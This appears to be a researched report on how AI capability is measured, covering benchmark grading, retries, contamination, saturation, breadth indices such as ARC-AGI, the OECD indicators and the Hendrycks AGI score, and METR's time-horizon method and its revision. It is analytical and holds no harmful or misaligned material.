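The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so its scores could still help a developer choose between them, but they would badly mislead a forecaster. They showed GPT-5.5 passing more than five times as often as the earlier models, when the real increase was less than twofold. A bathroom redesign project shows how this can happen. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude, misshapen 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice its flaws, and today's AI systems are still poor at operating such software.

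OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues still don't consider it a full substitute for human graders. The Center for AI Safety's experience suggests that a grader has to be rechecked with each new generation of models.

Human scores also need scrutiny. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement was likely because nearly every project failed in that round. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. The evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on each judgement. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *Remote Labor Index*, gives the verdict "Not enough info". The very low early scores are probably about right, since an empty file is easy to reject, but the judgements will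 become harder as the work improves.

A pass rate also counts all failures equally. When experts re-examined tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a human on GDPval, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker. They rated about 3% of the failures catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. A hospital would care far more about those failures than about a few points on the overall score.

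### Tools, attempts and computing budget

On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 scored 1.7% with a scaffold that let it use typed commands and 0.8% with one that had it operate a desktop with a mouse and keyboard. The difference is only two projects, so by itself it is weak evidence that the scaffold mattered. GDPval provides clearer evidence that setup affects scores. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work, including by converting each document to images and inspecting them. The share of runs in which it inspected its pages this way rose from 15% to 97%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

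The rise in Remote Labor Index scores from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects both better models and a much better set-up. According to Brand and Burnham, the first evaluations had a one-hour limit and little relevant software installed. By July 2026, each model had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a powerful graphics processor when the project needed one. The Center for AI Safety had also added a second AI agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Running one of the 2025 models in the new set-up would show how much of the increase came from the models and how much from the set-up.

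Even models in the same round may have different budgets. The limit per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Safety gave Fable 5 more because it costs more for the same amount of text, and set the limits high enough that most projects wouldn't reach them. That is a reasonable way to find out what each model can do, but a buyer with $50 to spend would need a different test.

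Developers also choose how long a model may reason before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports the highest scores at any effort setting. For the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI published a curve showing how performance changed with effort. A scenario that uses the maximum score should also state the reasoning budget used. The curve is more useful because readers can see how the model performs at the effort they can afford, and cost may need its own axis.

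### Reliability over repeated tasks

Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds over repeated attempts and similar tasks. It matters most when one task depends on another. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of success on each task, and failures are independent. Its chance of completing ten tasks in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To complete all ten 90% of the time, it would need to succeed on about 99% of individual tasks. For the same reason, researchers state a time horizon at a particular success rate.

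If failures are independent and somebody can recognise them, a second attempt raises a 90% success rate to 99%, and a third raises it to 99.9%. But if the system fails because one invoice in ten is handwritten and it can't read handwriting, it will fail on the same invoices every time, and its success rate will stay at 90%.

Real systems fall between these extremes. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If each attempt had an independent 55.9% chance of success, the model would have solved 96% of the tasks within four. Apparently, it kept failing most of the tasks it had failed the first time. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2% on the same test, so retrying fixed a much larger share of its failures.

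Whether a system's repeated attempts fail independently can determine whether it is worth using. In the GDPval data, a professional needed 404 minutes for an average task and 109 minutes to review an AI attempt. GPT-5 took four or five minutes to produce an attempt and won 39% of the time. A professional could let GPT-5 try twice and do the task personally if both attempts fail. The average time would be about 333 minutes if the attempts are independent, as Patwardhan and colleagues assume in their formula for retries. If the second attempt always fails wherever the first did, the average rises to 429 minutes, which is longer than working without AI. The real figure is probably in between, since a professional would normally use the first failure to write better instructions.

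Repeated failures are easier to manage than random ones because people can learn to expect them. An accounts office that knows its system can't read handwriting will give the handwritten invoices to a clerk. If the errors are random, someone has to check every invoice. Both systems could score 90%, so testers should run each task several times and report how the failures are distributed.

### Contamination and saturation

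A score can also be too high because of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test's questions or answers, or material close enough to give them away. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private to reduce this risk. GDPval is more exposed because OpenAI has published the 220 tasks it uses for the main scores. Models can also search the web during the test, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's tasks are written as if from a date that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

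Testing models on new problems gives some idea of how much contamination affects scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that models might have learned about these flaws in training, so it built another version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra's score fell to 39.0% and Sol's to 5.5%. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may have been harder to exploit. The new version also revealed a large gap between the two models, which the old version had hidden because Astra had already reached the maximum score.

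A benchmark is saturated when the best systems have nearly completed it, so it no longer separates them. This can happen very quickly. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, the best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025 (QbitAI, 2026, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. If a planner had used Tier 4 in July 2025 to define advanced mathematical ability for a 2030 scenario, the scale would have had almost no room left to measure improvement after 14 months. Mathematical progress continued, however. OpenAI announced in the same month that Astra had helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best bound of 240.

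A benchmark can saturate well below 100%. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from history to genetics, was for years the standard test of language models. The best score was 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% without cheating. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and differences that small may be noise.

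When test designers write harder questions or revise old ones, long trends become difficult to follow. On APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and corporate law, the best score in February 2026 was 30%. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page now shows 75.5%, but for version 1.1, so some of the increase may come from changes to the test.

Patwardhan and colleagues suggest another solution for GDPval: replacing the human work in each comparison with the output of increasingly strong models. The scores would still separate new systems from old ones, but they would no longer measure how AI compares with a professional. A scenario writer who needs that comparison in 2030 will have to find harder tasks that people can still do and pay people to do them.

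## Measuring breadth across tasks

A breadth figure such as "120 of 200 kinds of task" depends on which tasks are on the list, how well a system must do each one, and how much each one counts. Researchers disagree about all three, and the choices affect one another. If a planner replaces the entry for bookkeeping with ten narrower ones, such as invoices, payroll and tax returns, a system that is good at bookkeeping gains nine more kinds of task without improving. So even a list that counts every entry equally gives more weight to the subjects its author divided more finely. The required level of performance matters just as much. In the earlier example, raising it cut the office assistant's count from 120 kinds of task to five.

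Listing the tasks is the hardest part of measuring breadth, since the list can never be complete. Some researchers have drawn tasks from mathematics, paid work or human psychology. Others avoid listing tasks and measure how efficiently a system learns new ones.

### Every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed the longest list possible: every environment that a computer program could generate, from noughts and crosses to a simulated city. They define an agent's intelligence as

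Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum covers all computable environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, while one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one millionth. The formula needs no threshold, since partial success earns partial credit.

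Legg and Hutter justify these weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts their idea of judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects this justification. Under these weights, an agent could run a hospital ward disastrously with almost no effect on its score, because a program that simulated the ward would be many thousands of bits long.

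Nobody can calculate the score exactly because no general method finds the shortest program for an environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a prototype test that estimates the score and used it to compare several artificial agents. The definition shows that breadth can have a precise meaning without reference to people, but it won't help a planner choose between two AI office assistants.

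### Paid work

A list of occupations is much closer to what a labour ministry needs. O*NET, a US database, describes the tasks involved in about 900 occupations, compared with the 44 in GDPval. Occupations can also be weighted using existing data on employment or wages, but the two weightings can give different results. Suppose a system can do the work of 30 occupations out of 100, and those 30 account for 40% of workers but only 20% of wages. Its breadth is 30%, 40% or 20%, depending on whether the planner counts occupations, workers or wages.

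Testing a system on every task in every occupation would be very expensive, so some researchers compare written descriptions of tasks and AI capabilities instead. Awuah-Gyasi and Estrada used language models to measure how closely descriptions of over 19,000 occupational tasks match those of 338 AI capabilities. This can help identify tasks worth testing, but a close match doesn't show that a system can do the work. For example, the description "detects tumours in scans" fits a radiologist's job equally well whether the system is right 60% or 99% of the time.

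A list of paid tasks also leaves out unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children. And it describes how people divide up work today, which may change once firms have capable AI.

### Learning unfamiliar tasks

A high score on a familiar task may show only that a developer trained the system heavily for it. François Chollet, the researcher who devised the ARC-AGI tests, therefore prefers to measure how efficiently a system learns. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, likewise defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. Measuring learning efficiency avoids the need for a complete list of tasks, because a system that learns quickly enough could pick up whatever the list omits.

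ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), said that scores on ARC-AGI-1 had taken four years to rise from 0% to 5%, before OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7%. ARC-AGI-2 was harder, and ARC Prize reported a top score of 24% in its 2025 competition. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%.

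ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 game-like environments without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The test measures whether the player succeeds and in how many actions. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

A few weeks after the release of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the blogger ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, reported that they had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. By November, models from three companies had scored above 97%. The table gives a selection from ARC Prize's *Results*:

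| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the puzzles but 70 points apart on the games, so being good at one kind of unfamiliar task evidently doesn't guarantee being good at another. But some of the gap may come from the scaffold. GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7% with a scaffold that kept only the notes the model chose to write, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps.

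With the second scaffold and the highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need more exploration than people even after it learned to finish the games. ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI, because the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals. That caution seems right, since GPT-6.2 scored 100% on the games but fell short of an employee's standard in Epoch AI's trial of real work.

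### The OECD's nine indicators

A list of human abilities is much shorter than a list of tasks. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* gives this as one reason to measure AI by abilities rather than tasks, since an official can follow nine scales but not tens of thousands of tasks. Another reason is that most tasks require several abilities, and AI may have only some of them.

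Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. A group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales over five years, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The experts used formal tests where these existed. For abilities such as creativity and social interaction, they had to rely much more on examples and their own judgement.

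The OECD ratings date from November 2024. The last column gives an example of what the next level would require.

| Indicator | Rating | Example from the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Hold a conversation that depends on context, in a wide range of languages |
| Social interaction | 2 | Coordinate turn-taking at an intersection |
| Problem solving | 2 | Solve a medical or engineering problem described in everyday words |
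| Creativity | 3 | Write a wedding speech that is funny, personal and appropriate |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2–3 | Work out whether some paperwork has all its attachments |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Do household tasks in changing conditions |
| Vision | 3 | Guide a robot through varied kitchen tasks |
| Manipulation | 2 | Set a table for a meal |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Both transport items and clean in a hospital |

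The ratings describe the best systems in each field, so no single system has this profile. The language rating is based on a chatbot, and the manipulation rating is based on factory robots. A planner who reads the table as a description of one machine will overestimate the breadth of any single system.

Systems with the same rating for an ability can also have such different strengths that one could hardly replace the other. ChatGPT 4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO both reached level 2 for social interaction. ChatGPT has good social memory but no body, whereas AIBO has a body and some social perception but is worse at solving social problems.

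The examples would also mislead anyone who used them as milestones, because their levels don't track overall difficulty. At level 1 of the metacognition scale, a robot must cook a cold soup for lactose-intolerant guests and say how long it will take. At level 5, an assistant must find a file whose name refers to something like an eclipse and email it to Jason. The second task is far easier for today's software. The scale ranks only how much a task requires a system to monitor its own thinking, and the soup task is difficult for other reasons.

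The OECD planned its first update for early 2026. In June, the project page for *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* listed a new measure of how exposed jobs are to AI but no revised ratings. The ratings from November 2024 predate every model in the ARC-AGI table, so they are a poor guide to what current frontier models can do, although the scales may stay useful for longer.

### Ten abilities with equal weights

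*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also starts from human abilities, but gives a single system a score out of 100. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of cognitive abilities and the skill at each. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which test scores tend to rise and fall together.

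Researchers who accept the theory still use different lists of abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that one standard version has 16 broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses only five domains from the theory and scores each as 0, 0.5 or 1.

Each of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues use is worth 10 points:

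| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

An evaluator might test memory storage by asking a system to repeat an address it was given earlier in the day or apply a formatting rule it was given earlier in the week. The retrieval tests include a question about Napoleon's campaign in South Africa, which never took place, to see whether the system invents an answer.

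Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks but do not provide a fixed set of questions. Evaluators can therefore switch to better tests as they appear, which helps with saturation and contamination. But evaluators also have to decide whether a system has passed, so two of them could reach different total scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly points out that psychology determines the theory, but the evaluator still chooses how to adapt human tests to machines, what memory the machine may use and how to combine the results.

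Weighting the domains equally is also a choice. Dropping speed and counting reasoning twice would raise GPT-5's total from 57 to 61 and lower GPT-4's from 27 to 24. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) objects that a system could earn 9 points for speed even if it couldn't remember anything between sessions. The weights within each domain are just as debatable. Planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, and calculus is worth two.

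Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, and they warn that a system with a total of 90 could completely lack long-term memory. They recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the scheme provides little information about the systems of late 2026.

Another dispute is whether tools should count. They should, because capability belongs to the whole system. A developer can make up for a model's poor long-term memory by giving it a very long text to work from, and can reduce invented facts by letting it search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues regard these as workarounds that hide a weakness. The disagreement matters less if the test is demanding enough. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long texts become inadequate when a task involves days or weeks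 of accumulated information, and an evaluator can check this by giving the complete system such a task.

### Uneven capability

GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage. Researchers call such a profile "jagged", meaning that a system is far ahead of people in some areas and far behind in others that people find easy. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-4 and GPT-5 both did best in areas where training data is plentiful, such as general knowledge and writing.

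This makes it risky to guess a system's breadth from a few impressive results. An employer can safely assume that a person with a mathematics degree will remember a conversation from yesterday, but GPT-5's mathematics score would not have justified the same assumption about GPT-5.

It is equally risky to assume that a gap will last. On ARC-AGI-3, the best models' scores rose from below 1% to nearly 100% within months. A scenario for 2030 should include systems with uneven abilities, but there is no good reason to give them the same weaknesses as the systems of 2025.

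### How averages change the ranking

How one combines the scores also matters when a system performs unevenly across tasks. Suppose system A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three tasks, and system B scores 0.7 on all of them.

| Method | System A | System B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.70 | Tie |
| Geometric mean | 0.62 | 0.70 | B |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.70 | B |
| Number of tasks above 0.8 | 2 | 0 | A |
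| Number of tasks above 0.6 | 2 | 3 | B |

The arithmetic mean lets a strong result make up for a weak one. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a single low score reduces it more. The last two rows show that changing the threshold alone can reverse the ranking. Changing the weights can also reverse it. A's arithmetic mean falls to 0.60 if the third task counts for half of the total and rises to 0.84 if it counts for a tenth, while B's stays at 0.70.

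The right method depends on how people will use the system. A firm that can give the third task to a clerk should prefer A. Someone who needs one system to do all three tasks without help should probably prefer B, because A is likely to fail at the third.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a general system needs adequate ability in every domain, so a measure of AGI should penalise weak spots. Using scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, he gives GPT-5 a total of 58% but a geometric mean of only 16%.

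That figure is less informative than it looks because it depends heavily on the tiny positive number that Fourati substitutes for zeros. GPT-5 scored zero in one domain, so without the substitution its geometric mean would be zero. If he had used 1% instead, GPT-5 would have scored about 39%.

Fourati prefers a score that combines a range of averaging methods, from the arithmetic mean to one even stricter than the geometric mean. GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7%. In support, he notes that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to its arithmetic mean of 58%. This is weak evidence, because an easier set of puzzles would have supported the arithmetic mean.

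### Do human scales suit machines?

The OECD and Hendrycks and colleagues both describe machines in terms of human abilities. A fair objection is that machines' abilities may not divide up in the same way. Psychologists grouped human abilities by studying correlations between people's test scores. Because of these correlations, a short test can measure much of what a person can do, but the same correlations may not hold for AI. Whether a single general factor explains AI benchmark scores is a separate question, which matters for combining them into an index.

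The speed scores show how a test designed for humans can mislead when applied to AI. GPT-5 can read and write faster than any person, yet it scored 3 out of 10 because it passed only the reading, writing and arithmetic tests. The other seven cover skills such as reacting to a sound or moving a pointer. A business would learn almost nothing from that score about how quickly GPT-5 could summarise a thousand contracts.

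Scales based on human abilities can also omit what is most unusual about machines, such as the ability to run thousands of identical copies at once, which has no human equivalent. The OECD creativity scale acknowledges that machine creativity may eventually need different dimensions, and the OECD may extend its scales to abilities that people lack.

The OECD replies that human abilities change very slowly, so the scales will remain useful as AI benchmarks are replaced. The scales also allow a direct comparison with jobs. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* rates adapting lessons to students' needs at level 5 for language and social interaction and level 4 for problem solving. By the November 2024 ratings, AI was two levels short on language and problem solving and three short on social interaction. The new OECD exposure measure extends this approach to whole occupations.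 By that measure, AI is closest to meeting the requirements of routine administrative work and furthest from meeting those of jobs that involve complex decisions and responsibility for them.

Hendrycks and colleagues can also reply that they test many narrow abilities separately, so they don't need to assume that a system with one ability has the others. This answers much of the objection about correlations, but not for abilities missing from their list.

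These replies justify using human abilities to decide what to test and to explain the results to people outside the field, but not inferring from an ability score that a machine can or can't do a job. A dishwasher cleans plates without the dexterity a person needs at the sink, and a system might match a teacher on every scale and still be unable to keep a class of thirty quiet. Finding out whether a system can do a particular job requires testing it on that job.

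## Calculating the length of task a system can complete

A percentage score can't track progress for long, because the AI systems of 2025 would get full marks on any test easy enough for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to score above zero. The time horizon puts both on one scale by measuring a task's difficulty by the time a person needs to do it. It is the length of task at which researchers predict that a system will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who work mostly at METR, set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and estimated that GPT-2 had a time horizon of 2 seconds and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes.

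The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. The relationship was strong on METR's tasks, where the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in how often models succeeded. But success on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects did not fall as the projects got longer.

### Collecting tasks and timing people

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three collections. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a set of mainly software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven were eight-hour machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. The other 66 were single steps in a programmer's work, each lasting 30 seconds or less. METR wrote these short tasks because models from before 2023 could complete almost none of the longer ones.

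| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Choose which of four files is a shell script |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite parts of a program that tests trading strategies, aiming to make it 30 times faster |

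All the tasks have automatic scoring, which excludes work that only a person can judge.

METR then hired professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they could, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. These professionals had about five years of experience on average, in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The original study drew on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, researchers had to estimate how long a professional would take.

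A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If two people finish a task in one hour each and a third takes eight hours, the ordinary mean is 3 hours 20 minutes, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 1 × 8, which is two hours. One very slow worker has less effect on the geometric mean, which also suits a method that treats each doubling of length as an equal step. The calculation excludes attempts in which people gave up or got the task wrong. These made up almost half of the human attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and excluding them is one source of measurement error.

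### Running the AI and fitting the curve

The next step is to run the AI on the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators first try each model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times on each task in the main set (the original study used about eight runs), with limits on time and the amount of text it can process. Reviewers check the results for cheating. The runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks because software breaks and some tasks need repair.

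Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. For RE-Bench, this is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR also gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another, which limits the extra weight a subject gets from being split into many similar tasks. Each task in a family of nine gets a weight of 1/√9, or one third, so the whole family counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

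METR then fits a curve that predicts success from task length:

p = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the system's 50% time horizon. The slope, β, sets how sharply p falls each time the task length doubles. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the system's recorded successes and failures. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p = σ(0) = 0.5, which is why h is the 50% horizon.

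Suppose a system has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6. The formula gives these predictions:

| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which σ(x) is 0.8, which happens when x is the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, or about 1.39. Dividing this by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task must be 2.31 doublings shorter than 120 minutes. Since 2^2.31 is about 5, the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

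GPT-5's original horizon estimates were close to this example. The forum user tdo (2025) relayed them in *tdko's Shortform* as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.56. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes of about 0.5 to 0.7.

So a manager can learn very little from a headline figure of two hours about which jobs the system can do dependably. In the worked example, the horizon for 99% success is only 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. For example, if the scoring were wrong on 2% of tasks, even a perfect system could not reach 99%.

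The curve also assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026) relaxed this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, so it was easier for time horizons to grow through that range than it would be to grow by the same multiple elsewhere.

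### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour time horizon refers to two hours of human working time. METR states that a time horizon is not how long a system can run by itself. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go and need to look up less. A system with a two-hour horizon might therefore finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. Another system could run all night and still have a ten-minute horizon if it failed at tasks that take people longer than that.

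METR measures a task's length by how long it takes hired professionals who are new to the project. The tasks contain all the information needed to do them, so these professionals start with no more background than the AI. METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. An experienced employee can be much quicker. When Kwa and colleagues tested people on real problems in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. The AI's success rate matched the rate predicted from the contractors' times and was lower than the rate predicted from the maintainers' times.

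An employer who enters an experienced programmer's time into the formula, instead of a newcomer's, will overestimate the system's chance of success. Suppose an experienced programmer can fix a fault in 20 minutes, but a newcomer might need between 100 minutes and six hours. The system in the worked example would then have between a 54% and a 28% chance of success. If the employer enters 20 minutes, the formula gives 80% or more.

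Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, so the figure doesn't apply directly to other kinds of work. METR has found similar growth in other domains, but from different starting levels.

A long task must also be one coherent job. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems takes a person 1,000 hours, but METR counts it as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share the work. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault and the worker has to remember what they have already tried. An insurance office that processes 500 simple claims a day may therefore gain little from a longer horizon, because it needs high reliability on short tasks. The horizon is much more relevant to a firm that wants to replace its claims software.

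A system with a 50% success rate on tasks near its horizon may succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This limits how much retrying can help. Suppose GPT-5 has a 50% chance on each attempt at the tasks with mixed results. It will complete half of all the tasks on the first attempt, 58% within two, and at most two thirds however many attempts it gets. If each attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, it would complete 75% within two attempts. Planners would therefore benefit from knowing which two-hour tasks a system can do, which they can't learn from the horizon alone.

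### From single estimates to a doubling time

To calculate the doubling time, Kwa and colleagues plotted the time horizons of frontier models against their release dates. They put the horizons on a logarithmic scale, so that steady doubling would appear as a straight line. The best-fitting line had a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizon doubled nearly 12 times between GPT-2, at 2 seconds, and o3, at 110 minutes. Raising the required success rate to 80% made the horizons much shorter but barely changed the doubling time, which was 204 days.

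Some of this growth came from better recovery after mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and by OpenAI's later model o1. In 12 of its 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. A longer task gives a system more chances to go wrong, so a system that corrects its errors can get much further even if it makes just as many. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4, perhaps because it was failing on harder tasks.

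The researchers had more confidence in the doubling time than in any single horizon. All the models attempt the same tasks, so if the tasks happen to be easy for AI, every horizon will be too long but the slope of the line on the chart will stay the same. However, if the short tasks are unusually hard for AI and the long ones unusually easy, the older models' horizons will be too short and the newer models' too long, and the line will be too steep. METR's first revision of its tasks showed how much the mix of tasks can matter.

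### How new tasks changed the trend

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the original suite, now called Time Horizon 1.0, with a suite of 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, mostly because they had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. It also revised 53 tasks, changing the human time estimates for 26 of them. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the new suite has 157 tasks from HCAST, five from RE-Bench and 66 very short tasks, the same number as before.

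METR mainly wanted more long tasks. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of these and relied on estimates for the rest. The additions reduced the uncertainty for the strongest models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

The new suite also changed the estimates themselves:

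| Model | Original suite (minutes) | Revised suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

On the revised suite, the same older models had shorter horizons and the same newer ones had longer horizons. Between the first version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon doubled 4.7 times on the original suite and 5.9 times on the revised one. The two models were released 29 months apart, so the average doubling time falls from 6.2 months to 4.9. METR also fitted a line to all the frontier models since 2023, and found a doubling time of 165 days on the original suite and 131 on the revised one.

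METR had also started using different software to run the tests, which could have been another cause. It checked this by running three models on both suites with both sets of software:

| Model | Original tasks, old software | Revised tasks, old software | Original tasks, new software | Revised tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6 min | 6.0 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 56 min | 59 min | 57 min |
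| o3 | 94 min | 116 min | 78 min | 119 min |

With the old software, o3's horizon was 10 times GPT-4o's on the original tasks and 19 times on the revised ones. With the new software, the ratios were 13 and 24. Changing the tasks nearly doubled the ratio in both cases, so the revised tasks probably account for most of the steeper trend. METR likewise attributes only a small share of the changes to the software.

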